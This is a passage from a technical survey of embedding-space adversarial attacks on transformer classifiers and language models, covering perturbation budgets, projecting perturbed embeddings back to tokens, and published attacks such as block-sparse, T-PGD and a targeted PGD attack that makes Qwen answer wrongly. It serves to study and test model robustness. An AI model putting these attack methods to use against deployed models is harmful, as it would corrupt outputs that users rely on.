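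Miyato and colleagues closed the loophole by replacing each embedding $v_k$ with a normalised one:

$$\bar{v}_k = \frac{v_k - \mu}{\sigma}, \qquad \mu = \sum_j f_j v_j, \qquad \sigma^2 = \sum_j f_j (v_j - \mu)^2,$$

where $f_j$ is the frequency of word $j$ in the training texts. Enlarging every embedding enlarges μ and σ by the same factor, which then cancels.

The normalisation also lets us judge how large ε is. If it works coordinate by coordinate, each coordinate has a variance of 1 over ordinary text, so an embedding of 256 numbers has a typical length of $\sqrt{256} = 16$. Film reviews in their IMDB dataset average 239 words, so the joined vector for a review of that size has a length of about 247. Their ε of 5 is about 2% of that.

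BERT adds the token, position and segment vectors and then applies layer normalisation, which subtracts the mean of a vector's coordinates, divides by their standard deviation, and applies a learned scale and shift. Doubling all three sets of vectors therefore leaves the result almost unchanged, so the later weights don't need to change.

Later, *FreeLB* (Zhu, Cheng and colleagues, 2019) trained BERT and similar models against embedding perturbations without normalising the embeddings. *Repurposing Adversarial Perturbations for Continual Learning* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) froze the embeddings of a Llama model during training so that ε kept the same meaning from one task to the next. A finished model's embeddings don't grow during an attack, but the same ε is still a larger relative change for a model with smaller embeddings.

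### Budgets per sequence, per token and per coordinate

A budget can limit the whole matrix δ, each of its rows, or each of its numbers.

| Budget | What ε limits | Step of size α | Projection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Per sequence | The $\ell_2$ length of the whole matrix (its Frobenius norm) | The whole gradient, rescaled to length α | Rescale δ to length ε if it is longer |
| Per token | The $\ell_2$ length of each row | Each row of the gradient, rescaled to length α | Rescale each row that is longer than ε |
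| Per coordinate | The size of each number | α times the sign of each number | Clip each number to [−ε, ε] |

Miyato, Zhu, Liu and their colleagues all use a sequence budget. *Efficient Adversarial Training in LLMs with Continuous Attacks* (2024) limits the perturbation of each token embedding separately. The coordinate budget is common in verification, where researchers try to prove that no permitted perturbation can change a model's behaviour. In *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026), Zhang, Huang and colleagues call this budget the standard threat model for verifying transformers.

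Whether the budget applies to the whole sequence or to each token determines which words the attack changes. Suppose the gradient rows for "amazing", "movie" and "this" have lengths 4, 3 and 0.1, and the other rows are zero. With a sequence budget, a step of length 1 moves the three embeddings by 0.80, 0.60 and 0.02. With a token budget, a step of length 1 moves each of them by 1, although "this" has almost no effect on the loss. The sequence budget lets the attack concentrate on the words that most affect the loss, but it also allows the whole change to go into one word, which a token budget prevents.

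Li and Qiu (2020), in *TAVAT*, object that a single limit on the sequence ignores the differences between tokens. Their token-aware virtual adversarial training rescales the gradient separately for each token, then multiplies each token's updated perturbation by a scaling index,

$$n^i = \frac{\|\eta^i\|}{\max_j \|\eta^j\|},$$

where $\eta^i$ is the current perturbation of token $i$. If three tokens have perturbations of length 0.2, 0.1 and 0.05, their indices are 1, 0.5 and 0.25. A final projection then applies one limit to the whole sequence. The method therefore distributes the perturbation by token, but it doesn't give each token a fixed budget of its own.

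Adding the token-level step to the training method raised BERT's accuracy on unaltered text from 72.5% to 74.0% on RTE, a small dataset about whether one sentence follows from another. This suggests that the distribution matters in training, but it doesn't show which budget makes the better test.

A random starting perturbation must also fit the budget. For a text of 128 tokens with embeddings of width 768, the uniform draw used for a coordinate budget would be about 181 times as long as a sequence budget allows. Zhu and colleagues divide the draw by the square root of the number of coordinates, so its typical length is 0.58ε.

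They also ran PGD from 100 random starts on RoBERTa, a close relative of BERT, and reached almost the same loss each time. This agrees with Mądry and colleagues' results on images. However, the budget was only 1% of the length of $E$, and the loss is closer to linear over short distances.

### Converting between budgets

BERT's standard version has embeddings of width 768. A coordinate budget of 0.01 lets each token embedding move by an $\ell_2$ distance of up to

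$$0.01 \times \sqrt{768} = 0.277,$$

and lets a text of 128 tokens move by up to

$$0.01 \times \sqrt{128 \times 768} = 3.14.$$

Every perturbation within the coordinate budget of 0.01 is also within a sequence budget of 3.14, but the reverse is not true. The sequence budget would let the attack move a single token by 3.14, eleven times as far as the coordinate budget allows.

Attacks that a paper reports under two different norms may therefore differ considerably in strength. Liu and colleagues test with an $\ell_2$ budget of 0.1 per sequence and, for FGSM, an $\ell_\infty$ budget of 0.0005. Their model, Llama 3.2 3B, has embeddings of width 3,072, so on an input of 100 tokens the $\ell_\infty$ budget permits an $\ell_2$ change of up to 0.28, nearly three times the $\ell_2$ budget.

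Text length matters as well. The table uses width 768 and counts only real tokens, because the attention mask hides padding from the model.

| Tokens in the text | Largest total change with a coordinate budget of 0.01 | Change per token if the attack spreads a sequence budget of 3.14 evenly |
|---|---|---|
| 9 | 0.83 | 1.05 |
| 128 | 3.14 | 0.28 |
| 512 | 6.27 | 0.14 |

A coordinate or token budget allows the same change to each token whatever the text's length, so the total change grows with length. A fixed sequence budget allows much larger changes per token in short texts. An ε that moves each token of a 128-token review by 0.28 can move each token of a nine-token review by 1.05, which is about the full length of a typical BERT embedding. If a test set mixes short and long reviews, this difference alone can make the model look weak on the short ones.

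One remedy is to make ε a fraction of the norm of $E$, as Zhu and colleagues did in their test of random starts. The norm grows roughly with the square root of the number of tokens, so the average change per token stays about the same, although the attack can still concentrate the whole change on one token.

### Calibrating ε

The typical length of an embedding and the distance to the nearest other token help show whether ε is small. Li, Zhou and colleagues (2020) measured both for BERT in *On the Sentence Embeddings from Pre-trained Language Models*, grouping words by how common they are. The last column compares the distances with the per-token change of 0.277.

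| Frequency rank of the word | Mean length of the embedding | Mean distance to the three nearest embeddings | 0.277 as a share of that distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top 100 | 0.95 | 0.77 | 36% |
| 100 to 500 | 1.04 | 0.93 | 30% |
| 500 to 5,000 | 1.22 | 1.16 | 24% |
| Beyond 5,000 | 1.45 | 1.30 | 21% |

An ε of 0.01 per coordinate lets the attack move a common word's embedding more than a third of the way to its neighbours. The same ε is a stricter limit for rare words, whose embeddings have larger norms and are further apart.

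Half the distance to the nearest other token is a natural threshold. By the triangle inequality, an embedding that has moved less than half that distance is still closer to its own token than to any other. The averages in the table can't guarantee this for a particular word, because the nearest neighbour is closer than the average of three and some words have very close neighbours. A tester should measure the distances on the model under test:

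1. Look up the embedding of every token that occurs in the test texts.
2. For each one, compute the distance to the nearest other row of the embedding table, using the same norm as the budget.
3. Record the smallest and the median distance, and report ε as a fraction of each.
4. Run the attack at several values of ε on both sides of half the smallest distance.

Zhang and colleagues, who work partly with BERT-tiny (a very small version of BERT), similarly report that $\ell_\infty$ budgets of 0.001 to 0.002 are 3% to 7% of the distance to the nearest other token. On that scale, a budget of 0.01 would be about a third of the distance.

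Attacks with small budgets can still reduce accuracy. Liu and colleagues applied one step of PGD with a sequence budget of 0.1 to inputs from six tasks, then found the nearest token to each changed embedding by cosine similarity, which compares the directions of two vectors. The nearest token was the original one at every position. In a separate test, PGD on the input embeddings lowered their baseline model's average score over the six tasks from 53.2 to 32.3. They don't report the nearest tokens for the second test, so the two results together only suggest that accuracy can fall sharply while every changed embedding is still nearest to its original token.

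A random perturbation of the same length is a useful control. Miyato and colleagues point out that random noise in a high-dimensional space is nearly perpendicular to the gradient. A 128-token text has 98,304 embedding coordinates, so a random step typically changes the loss by about 1/314 as much as a step of the same length along the gradient, if the loss is close to linear. If random noise of length ε also changes many labels, ε is too large to show anything about adversarial directions.

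The value of ε alone is a poor measure of an attack's strength. *Interpretable Adversarial Perturbation in Input Embedding Space for Text* (2018) restricts perturbations to directions that lead towards other words. It used an ε of 15, compared with 5 for the method of Miyato and colleagues, but on a sentiment task the two methods produced models with nearly the same error on ordinary text, 6.08% and 6.12%.

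### Where to add the perturbation

In BERT, adding δ before or after the position vectors gives the model the same input, because $(e + \delta) + p = (e + p) + \delta$. Zhu and colleagues perturb only the word embeddings, but adding the same δ to the sum of the word, position and segment vectors would be equivalent. Many newer models don't add position vectors. They use rotary position encoding, which encodes position by rotating vectors inside the attention layers.

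Layer normalisation can greatly change the size of a perturbation. If the coordinates of a vector have a standard deviation of 0.05, normalisation multiplies a small perturbation by about 20, so a change of 0.01 becomes about 0.2. The learned scale then changes the size again. An ε chosen for one side of the normalisation therefore doesn't carry over to the other, and a threat model must specify whether ε applies before or after normalisation.

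The permitted regions before and after normalisation also differ in shape. Adding the same amount to every coordinate of a vector before normalisation has no effect, because the layer subtracts the mean. After normalisation, the same change can affect the output, and it creates vectors the layer could never produce, since its results always have a mean of zero before the learned scale and shift.

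An attack can also perturb the vectors in a later layer, but it then tests only the layers that follow. The vector at "movie" already contains information from the whole sentence by that point, so a budget per token no longer limits the change to one word. Distances between vectors also differ from those between token embeddings. *How Contextual are Contextualized Word Representations?* (2019) reports that the vectors in almost every layer of BERT and GPT-2 point in similar directions, and that the average cosine similarity between two random words in GPT-2's last layer is almost 1.

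Two vectors of length 10 are 14.1 apart if they are at right angles, but only 1.4 apart if their cosine similarity is 0.99. A perturbation of length 1 is 7% of the first distance and 71% of the second. Because the distances between vectors can differ between layers, a tester who moves the attack to another layer has to calibrate ε again.

The threat model should also list the positions that the attack may change. Users don't type the classification token or the separator, so a test meant to represent changes to a review should not perturb them. For models that receive an instruction along with the input, Liu and colleagues perturb only the input by default and treat perturbing both as a separate setting.

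### What the permitted region contains

If a coordinate or token budget is smaller than the distance to the nearest other token, the original is the only real text in the permitted region. A successful attack then shows that the model's output changes sharply near the original embeddings, but not that any rewording of the text would fool the model.

A budget for the whole sequence can be large enough to include other real texts. Replacing $k$ tokens with others at a distance of 1 changes the matrix by $\sqrt{k}$, so a budget of 3.14 allows up to nine such replacements. But nearly all points in the region don't correspond to any text, and PGD isn't constrained to end at one that does, so turning its result back into words requires a separate step.

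Zhu and colleagues claim that an attacker who changes embeddings is "strictly stronger" than one who changes text. This is true if δ has no limit, because the first attacker can imitate any token replacement, but otherwise it depends on ε. In BERT, the distance from a token's embedding to its neighbours is on average at least 80% of the embedding's length. If RoBERTa is similar, one replacement in a text of $n$ tokens changes the embedding matrix by roughly $0.8/\sqrt{n}$ of its length. The text would need about 6,400 tokens for that change to fit within the 1% limit of their random-start test, so at ordinary lengths the embedding attacker in that test could not make even one typical word replacement.

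### Does the attack describe a real attacker?

Miyato and colleagues wrote that the changed embeddings match no word and that an attacker "presumably does not have access to the word embedding layer". They therefore offered their method only as a way to make classifiers more accurate on ordinary text, not as a defence.

Embedding attacks are useful as stress tests. *Efficient Adversarial Training in LLMs with Continuous Attacks* argues that searching for harmful token sequences takes too much computation to repeat throughout training, because the number of possible sequences grows exponentially with their length. A gradient search over embeddings takes far less computation. If a model resisted every perturbation in a region large enough to include word replacements, it would also resist those replacements. PGD can quickly find perturbations in that region that the model fails to resist, but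 it can't prove that there are none.

Critics can reply that a model's weakness between texts may have little to do with its weakness on texts. An experiment by Zhang and colleagues gives this some support. It tested whether the attention patterns of two heads in BERT-tiny were provably stable (a head is one of several sets of attention weights that a layer computes in parallel). Within an $\ell_\infty$ budget of 0.002, the two heads gave indistinguishable results. Within a region built from the embeddings of five paraphrases, the most-attended token was provably stable in 43% to 57% of cases for one head and 0% to 57% for the other. The experiment covered only three sets of paraphrases on one tiny model and tested attention rather than labels, but it shows that a uniform box around the embeddings can miss differences that appear across real rewordings.

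Critics are right that an embedding-space attack alone does not show what a user could do to a classifier that accepts only text. Developers can still use the attack as a stress test to compare versions of the same model, provided that ε is the same fraction of the distances between token embeddings in each version.

Miljković, Gnjatović and colleagues (2026) suggest in *An Embedding-Space Adversarial Attack against the Qwen Large Language Model* that an attacker might inject changed embeddings through a programming interface, middleware or a compromised component. They note that filters which inspect only text would not detect the change. Some systems do accept embeddings directly, and for those the threat is real. But an attacker who has broken into the software between the tokenizer and the model could usually replace the model's answer, which is easier than computing gradients.

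Their experiment used targeted PGD with a coordinate budget on Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, a small model that generates text. The attack started from δ = 0 and lowered the cross-entropy of a chosen answer, with more weight on its first tokens. The prompt listed three test scores, 91 for Marko, 88 for Milan and 62 for Dusan, and asked who had the best result. The model correctly named Marko when unperturbed but named Milan under attack.

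This is their only example, and they report no success rate, number of steps or value of ε. The missing ε matters most because, with a large enough ε, the attack could swap the embeddings of the two names, which would make "Milan" the correct answer to the changed prompt.

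## How can a changed embedding be turned back into text?

The obvious method is nearest-token projection. At each position, it finds the row of the embedding table closest to the changed vector and puts that row's token in the text. A toy vocabulary of three tokens with two-dimensional embeddings shows how this can fail. Suppose a classifier scores one position by $z = x_1 - 0.5$ and labels the text positive when $z > 0$.

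| Token | Embedding | Score | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| good | (1.0, 0.0) | 0.5 | positive |
| nice | (0.6, −0.4) | 0.1 | positive |
| dull | (0.2, 0.6) | −0.3 | negative |

The original review contains "good". The attack lowers the score by reducing $x_1$, and the outcome depends on how much the budget allows $x_1$ to decrease.

| Distance moved | Changed vector | Score of the vector | Nearest token | Score of the token |
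|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | (0.75, 0) | 0.25 | good | 0.5 |
| 0.6 | (0.4, 0) | −0.1 | nice | 0.1 |
| 0.9 | (0.1, 0) | −0.4 | dull | −0.3 |

With a budget of ε = 0.25, projection returns the original token, so the text doesn't change. The nearest neighbour of "good" is "nice", 0.57 away, so any ε below half that distance, about 0.28, is too small to change the token.

With a budget of 0.6, the changed vector fools the classifier, but its nearest token, "nice", does not. The attack therefore fails on the text, even though another token in the vocabulary would have worked.

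### Projecting at the end or at every step

The move of 0.6 shows the risk of projecting only once, after the search has finished. *Character-level White-Box Adversarial Attacks against Transformers via Attachable Subwords Substitution* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2022) criticises nearest-word search for this kind of bias.

Projecting at every step ensures that each candidate is made of real tokens, but it can prevent the search from progressing. In the toy example, a step of 0.2 from "good" reaches (0.8, 0), and projection returns it to "good". The gradient there is unchanged, so the attack repeats the same step forever. With steps of 0.6, the attack reaches "nice" but gets no further, because the next step reaches (0, −0.4), which is still closest to "nice".

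*K-PGD*, an anonymous submission to the ICLR 2026 conference, contains a theory of projection onto discrete sets that helps explain the trap. Let $f$ be the quantity to minimise, which for an untargeted attack is the negative loss, and let η be the step size. A gradient step from $x$ followed by projection selects the permitted point $z$ with the smallest value of

$$Q(z; x) = f(x) + \nabla f(x)^\top (z - x) + \frac{1}{2\eta}\|z - x\|^2.$$

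Staying at $x$ gives $Q = f(x)$, so the search leaves one token for another only if the predicted fall in $f$ is greater than the squared distance between them divided by 2η. Moving from "good" to "nice" lowers the toy score by 0.4, and the squared distance is 0.32, so η must exceed 0.4. With a smaller step size, a search in an ordinary $\ell_2$ ball could move a shorter distance, but a search over a vocabulary has no tokens in between to move to.

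The convergence theorem in *K-PGD* does not remove this problem. For a convex region, such as a ball or a box, it shows that the search approaches a point where no small permitted move would help. For a general set, such as a vocabulary, it shows only that two successive points eventually come close together, apart from an allowance for approximate projection. A search stuck on one token also meets this condition, because its successive points are identical.

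A single step of 0.9 from "good" would reach "dull", but on a real network the gradient is reliable only over short distances. It is better to let several small steps add up before changing the text, and two of the three published attacks below do this in different ways.

### The block-sparse attack

Sadrizadeh, Dolamic and Frossard (2022), in *Block-Sparse Adversarial Attack to Fool Transformer-Based Text Classifiers*, project at every step and add a penalty so that few tokens change. Their attack solves

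$$\min_\delta \; -L(\theta, E + \delta, y) + \lambda \sum_{i=1}^{n} \|\delta_i\|_2,$$

where $\delta_i$ is the perturbation of token $i$, λ is the weight of the penalty, and every row of $E + \delta$ must be the embedding of a real token.

The penalty adds up the lengths of the rows of δ without squaring them, which favours concentrating the change in a few tokens. For example, moving one token by 1 gives a penalty of 1, while moving four tokens by 0.5 each gives a penalty of 2, even though δ has the same overall $\ell_2$ length in both cases.

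The search runs as follows:

1. Take a gradient step on all the embeddings with the Adam optimiser.
2. At each position, find the token whose embedding has the highest cosine similarity to the changed vector. (The printed formula has "argmin", but the description requires the maximum.)
3. If the resulting sentence is new, store it and continue from its embeddings. If the search has produced it before, continue from the unprojected vectors.
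4. Stop when the label changes. If the iterations run out, lower λ and try again.

The third step lets the search escape the trap. Suppose the toy search uses Euclidean distance, steps of 0.3 and no penalty. The first step returns "good", which the search stores. The next two steps add up to 0.6 and produce "nice". Five more steps add up to 1.5 and produce "dull". Image attacks can also cycle. In *Stop Walking in Circles! Bailing Out Early in Projected Gradient Descent*, Doldo, Everett and colleagues (2025) detect such cycles to end the attack early.

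Cosine similarity doesn't depend on a vector's length, so the nearest token by cosine similarity can differ from the nearest by Euclidean distance. For example, the vector (0.4, 0) points in the same direction as "good", so cosine projection returns "good", while Euclidean projection returns "nice".

The attack alternates gradient steps with projection but has no perturbation budget ε. It can place any token in the vocabulary at any position, and only the penalty and a minimum similarity score keep the text close to the original.

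Sadrizadeh and colleagues tested it on GPT-2 classifiers. Accuracy fell from 94.8% to 0.4% on AG News, a set of news items in four topics, and from 97.8% to 1.8% on Yelp business reviews. On MNLI, where the model must judge whether one sentence follows from another, accuracy fell from 81.7% to 3.0% when the attack changed the first sentence and to 1.3% when it changed the second.

The changed texts had an average similarity to the originals of between 0.82 and 0.87, measured with the Universal Sentence Encoder (a model that turns a text into a vector). In three of the four comparisons, GBDA, an attack that searches over token distributions, kept the texts more similar but left the classifier's accuracy higher. Sadrizadeh and colleagues plot the share of tokens changed for AG News but do not tabulate it, and they report no human judgements.

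### T-PGD

Yuan, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Bridge the Gap Between CV and NLP!*, replace nearest-token projection with a decoder. The decoder is BERT's masked-language-model head, the output layer originally trained to predict hidden words, which scores every token in the vocabulary at each position. Their attack, Textual PGD (T-PGD), perturbs the embeddings, passes them through several of BERT's layers and uses the head to turn the result into words. The choice of each word therefore depends on its context as well as its changed vector.

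The attacker computes gradients on a BERT model of their own and sees only the labels that the victim model returns, so T-PGD is not a white-box attack on the victim. It proceeds in these steps:

1. Hide one randomly chosen word, which the decoder will fill in, and add a small random perturbation to the embeddings.
2. Pass the perturbed embeddings through the first $m$ layers and decode the result. The value of $m$ is 7, 10 or 11, depending on the dataset.
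3. Query the victim if the decoded text is new and more similar to the original than any earlier candidate.
4. Stop if the victim gives a wrong label, the similarity is above a threshold and no word has turned into its antonym.
5. Otherwise, take another gradient step from the perturbed embeddings, not from the embeddings of the decoded words.

With nearest-token decoding, three steps of 0.3 in the toy example would produce "good", "nice" and "dull". The search tests "nice" as a candidate but continues from (0.4, 0), so it doesn't get stuck at "nice".

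The loss also includes a term that rewards accurate reconstruction of the original text. Without it, the success rate against a BERT sentiment model rose from 97% to 100%, but average similarity fell from 0.92 to 0.79.

T-PGD differs from strict PGD in two ways. When the perturbation exceeds ε, the algorithm draws a new starting perturbation instead of moving to the nearest permitted point. In the printed algorithm, each step adds the current perturbation δ to embeddings that already include the earlier perturbations, so ε limits each addition but not the total change.

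Yuan and colleagues tested T-PGD on 1,000 correctly classified texts from each of three datasets. Against BERT, it succeeded on 97.0% of texts from SST-2 (short sentences from film reviews), 94.0% from MNLI and 94.5% from AG News. Success rates against RoBERTa and two other transformers, ALBERT and XLNet, ranged from 93.6% to 99.3%. Yuan and colleagues report the share of words changed only for XLNet on SST-2, where it was 14.8%.

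Part of this success comes from decoding noisy vectors, which is enough to produce many damaging changes even without the gradient. When Yuan and colleagues replaced the gradient steps with random noise of the same mean and variance, the attack still succeeded on 47.5% of the SST-2 texts against BERT, though average similarity dropped to 0.79.

A poor decoder can change a text's meaning even before the attack begins. Sooksatra, Khanal and Rivas (2024), in *On Adversarial Examples for Text Classification by Perturbing Latent Representations*, trained their own decoder for a similar attack on AG News. Given an unperturbed story about American cyclists winning Olympic medals, it produced one about cricket in India. Their attack, a single FGSM step, succeeded on 15% to 33% of texts, depending on the topic. We can learn little about the original story from a successful attack if the decoded text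 describes a different event.

### PGD-BERT-Attack

The third method builds on BERT-Attack (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2020). The original attack uses no gradients from the victim model. It masks each word in turn, measures how much the correct label's score falls, and ranks the words by that fall. It then replaces the most important words one at a time with candidates from a masked language model until the label changes.

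Waghela, Sen and Rakshit (2024), in *Enhancing Adversarial Text Attacks on BERT Models with Projected Gradient Descent*, wrongly describe BERT-Attack as a gradient method and propose to improve it with PGD. Their update is

$$X' = \mathrm{Clip}_\varepsilon\big(X + \alpha \, \mathrm{sign}(\nabla_X J(\theta, X, y))\big),$$

where $J$ is the loss and $X$ stands for the "original input tokens", which an earlier step has converted to token numbers. The loss has no derivative with respect to a token number. If $X$ means the embeddings instead, the formula is an ordinary $\ell_\infty$ step, but Waghela and colleagues do not explain how the changed embeddings become words again.

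A further step projects the tokens onto a "perceptual space" defined by a model such as ResNet, which is an image classifier. The description specifies neither a set of permitted texts nor a distance, so this step is not a projection in the sense PGD requires. It also gives no values for ε or α. Although the description uses the terms of PGD, a reader could not reproduce the attack from it or confirm that the attack is PGD.

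BERT's reported accuracy fell from 95.6% to 4.2% on Yelp with 3.8% of words changed, and from 90.9% to 8.2% on the IMDB film reviews with 2.9% changed. On a fake-news dataset, it fell from 97.8% to 12.3% with 1.1% changed.

The comparison with BERT-Attack is weaker than it looks. The BERT-Attack figures on all four text classification datasets are identical to those Li and colleagues published, which suggests that Waghela and colleagues copied them instead of running both attacks on the same model. They also do not name the model they used to compute similarity, so their score of 0.94 on AG News may not be comparable with BERT-Attack's original 0.63. They leave human evaluation to future work.

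### Comparing the results

All three attacks have published results on AG News and MNLI. The table compares them on AG News because Sadrizadeh and Yuan used different MNLI test sets. Sadrizadeh and Waghela report accuracy before and after the attack, so their success rates in the table are calculated from those figures.

| Attack | Victim | Success on AG News | Similarity on AG News | Share of words changed | Human judgement |
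|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Block-sparse | GPT-2 | 99.6% | 0.87 | Plotted only | None |
| T-PGD | BERT | 94.5% | 0.75 | 14.8% (SST-2, XLNet) | 100 texts from SST-2 |
| PGD-BERT-Attack | BERT | 92.1% | 0.94 | 9.3% (AG News) | None |

These results are for models released between 2018 and 2020. They can't be used to rank the attacks, because the attacks were tested on different models and with different levels of access to them. Results also vary between studies of the same attack. BERT-Attack's success rate against BERT on AG News is 89% when calculated from Li and colleagues' figures, but Yuan and colleagues measured 81%.

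*K-PGD* appears to contain the only later re-run of any of the three. Its baseline is a nearest-token attack on GPT-2 that follows Sadrizadeh and colleagues. The paper proposes improving on this by grouping the vocabulary into clusters and searching only the most promising ones. If 50,000 tokens are split into 1,000 equal clusters and only one cluster is searched, the attack compares about 1,050 vectors per position instead of 50,000.

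The baseline succeeded in 61.5% to 93.0% of runs, below the rates in the original paper. These figures come from eleven settings that differ only in the number of clusters. The baseline does not use clusters, so its success rate should have been similar in every setting, but it varied by much more than the reported standard deviations of about two percentage points. The faster version succeeded more often than the baseline in every setting, although it only approximates the same projection. The re-run therefore gives some reason to doubt that nearest-token attacks succeed almost every time, but its results are too erratic to provide a better estimate.

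### When the text is tokenized again

An attack can end with a sequence of real tokens that the tokenizer would not produce from any text. To use the result, the attacker must join the tokens into text, which the classifier's tokenizer may then split differently. In an example from the character-level attack of Liu and colleagues, the pieces "bo", "sl" and "on" form "boslon", which the tokenizer splits into "bos" and "lon". The model then looks up embeddings that the attacker never tested.

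Their attack swaps pieces of words to imitate typing errors, such as "econ0my", which makes it especially prone to this problem. The tokenizer split 31.2% of the words differently the second time, but this caused only 3% of attacks to fail. To reduce the risk, they made the first and last pieces of each word as long as possible and changed only the middle.

Attacks that replace whole words should have less trouble, but nearest-token projection can choose a word fragment unless the code excludes fragments. The printed block-sparse algorithm checks the label on the projected embeddings, so it would not detect that the decoded text splits into different tokens. A tester can avoid the problem by decoding each result, tokenizing the text again and counting a success only if the classifier still gives the wrong label.

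### When the replacement changes the true label

The toy attack ended by replacing "good" with "dull". A review that calls a film dull is negative, so the classifier's new label is correct and the text is not an adversarial example.

Words with opposite meanings appear in similar contexts and so tend to have similar embeddings, which makes it likely that a word will be replaced with its opposite. Masked language models have the same weakness, since "good" and "bad" often fit the same gap. Li and colleagues and Yuan and colleagues therefore filter out antonyms, but a dictionary can't catch every change of meaning.

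The block-sparse attack's own examples show that it can be hard to tell whether an edit fooled the model or changed the correct label. In one review, the attack changed "0 for food quality" to "1 for food quality", and GPT-2's prediction switched from negative to positive, which is clearly the model's error. In an MNLI example, the first sentence states that an amphitheatre stages rock concerts in the summer. The attack changed "most rock concerts" take place there to "many rock concerts" in the second sentence, and GPT-2's prediction switched from "neutral" to "entailment", a label some readers would agree with.

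A high similarity score does not guarantee that a changed text keeps its original label. T-PGD's texts had an average similarity of 0.92 on SST-2 with BERT as the victim, yet human judges gave the original label to only 68% of a sample of 100, compared with 92% of unaltered sentences and 48% of BERT-Attack's texts. If we adjust for the judges' disagreement on unaltered sentences by dividing 0.68 by 0.92, about 74% of T-PGD's texts keep their label. Its success rate would then drop from 97% to roughly 72% if only valid adversarial examples were counted.

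Spelling changes preserve the label better. In Liu and colleagues' evaluation, human accuracy fell from 90.3% to 80.8% on AG News and from 91.2% to 82.2% on Yelp. Readers could usually work out the intended words.

A tester should mix a sample of the changed texts with originals and have people label them without knowing which are which, as Yuan and colleagues did. The success rate should then count only the changed texts that people still give the original label.

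## Can the attack search over token weights instead of embeddings?

An attack can give every token in the vocabulary a weight at each position of the text, then adjust the weights. The model receives the weighted average of the token embeddings,

$$\hat{e}_i = \sum_{j=1}^{V} w_{ij}\, e_j, \qquad w_{ij} \ge 0, \qquad \sum_{j=1}^{V} w_{ij} = 1,$$

where $V$ is the size of the vocabulary, $e_j$ is the embedding of token $j$, and $w_{ij}$ is its weight at position $i$. A weight of one on a single token gives that token's ordinary embedding, so the permitted region contains the original text and every other text of the same length.

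If $g_i$ is the gradient of the loss with respect to the embedding at position $i$, the derivative of the loss with respect to token $j$'s weight at that position is $e_j^\top g_i$, where $e_j$ is the token's embedding. A single backward pass therefore lets the attack estimate, for every token in the vocabulary, how the loss would change if the embedding at position $i$ moved slightly towards that token's embedding.

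In the toy vocabulary of the previous section, the classifier's score is the first coordinate of the embedding minus 0.5. The derivatives of the score with respect to the weights of "good", "nice" and "dull" are then their first coordinates, 1.0, 0.6 and 0.2. A step of size 0.5 that lowers the score takes the weights from (1, 0, 0) to (0.5, −0.3, −0.1). These don't sum to one and two are negative, so the attack projects them to the nearest valid weights, (0.8, 0, 0.2). Further steps continue in the same way:

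| Step | Weight of "good" | Weight of "nice" | Weight of "dull" | Score of the mixture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 | 0 | 0 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 0.8 | 0 | 0.2 | 0.34 |
| 2 | 0.6 | 0 | 0.4 | 0.18 |
| 3 | 0.4 | 0 | 0.6 | 0.02 |
| 4 | 0.2 | 0 | 0.8 | −0.14 |
| 5 | 0 | 0 | 1.0 | −0.30 |

Projecting to the nearest token at every step left the embedding search stuck at "good" or "nice". The search over weights keeps the progress from each step because weights between two tokens are also valid.

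### Projecting onto the simplex

The valid weights for one position form the probability simplex. *Efficient Projections onto the ℓ1-Ball for Learning in High Dimensions* (Duchi, Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues, 2008) describes a projection onto this simplex that works like the sorting method for the $\ell_1$ projection, but uses the weights themselves instead of their absolute values. The projection sorts the weights so that $\mu_1 \ge \mu_2 \ge \dots \ge \mu_V$ and computes the threshold $\tau_k = (\mu_1 + \dots + \mu_k - 1)/k$ for the largest $k$ at which $\mu_k > \tau_k$. It then subtracts this threshold from every weight and replaces negative results with zero.

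Suppose a gradient step on a sentiment classifier has left three candidate words with weights (0.9, 0.5, 0.1).

| $k$ | $\mu_k$ | $\tau_k$ | Is $\mu_k > \tau_k$? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 | −0.1 | yes |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.2 | yes |
| 3 | 0.1 | 0.167 | no |

The threshold is 0.2, and the result is (0.7, 0.3, 0).

Projection onto the simplex can set a token's weight to exactly zero. To minimise the squared distance while keeping the sum at one, the projection subtracts the same amount τ from every weight that stays positive. A weight below τ would become negative, which isn't allowed on the simplex, so it is set to zero. With three tokens, the simplex is a triangle, and a point beyond one of its edges usually projects onto that edge, where one weight is zero.

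A softmax also produces valid weights, but none of them is ever zero. Applied to the same three numbers, it gives (0.47, 0.32, 0.21). With a large vocabulary, many small weights can add up to a substantial part of the mixture, so the projection's zeros help the search narrow to a few tokens.

### The gap between a mixture and a token

The attack must eventually choose one token at each position, usually the one with the largest weight. That choice can undo its success. Suppose the three candidates are "solid", "decent" and "fine", that "solid" is the original word, and that the review would score 0.2, −0.6 or 0.1 with each of them. If the score is linear, the mixture (0.7, 0.3, 0) scores

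$$0.7 \times 0.2 + 0.3 \times (-0.6) = -0.04,$$

which the classifier labels negative. But "solid" has the largest weight, so the attack returns the original review, and the classifier labels it correctly.

In this example, "decent" would have worked. A linear score for a mixture is an average of its tokens' scores, so at least one token scores as low as the mixture. A transformer is not linear, so it may mislabel a mixture of two words even when it labels each word correctly. The tester should therefore convert the weights to text at every step, run the classifier on that text and keep the best result.

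The attack can also reduce the gap by limiting how evenly the weights spread. One measure of spread is the Gini index, $1 - \sum_j p_j^2$, where $p_j$ is the weight of token $j$ at one position. It is 0 for a single token and $1 - 1/k$ for an even mixture of $k$ tokens. In *Attacking Large Language Models with Projected Gradient Descent*, Geisler, Wollschläger and colleagues (2024) call their limit on this index an entropy projection, because the Gini index is a form of entropy.

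Let $k$ be the number of tokens with non-zero weight, and let $c$ be the even mixture that gives each of them a weight of $1/k$. Because the weights sum to one,

$$\|p - c\|_2^2 = \sum_j p_j^2 - \frac{1}{k}.$$

The Gini index is at most $S$ when $\sum_j p_j^2 \ge 1 - S$, which is the same condition as

$$\|p - c\|_2 \ge R, \qquad R = \sqrt{1 - S - \frac{1}{k}}.$$

The limit thus excludes a ball around the even mixture. If $p$ is at least $R$ away from $c$, the attack should leave it unchanged. If $p$ is closer than that, the attack moves it directly away from $c$ until the distance is $R$:

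$$p' = c + \frac{R}{\|p - c\|_2}(p - c).$$

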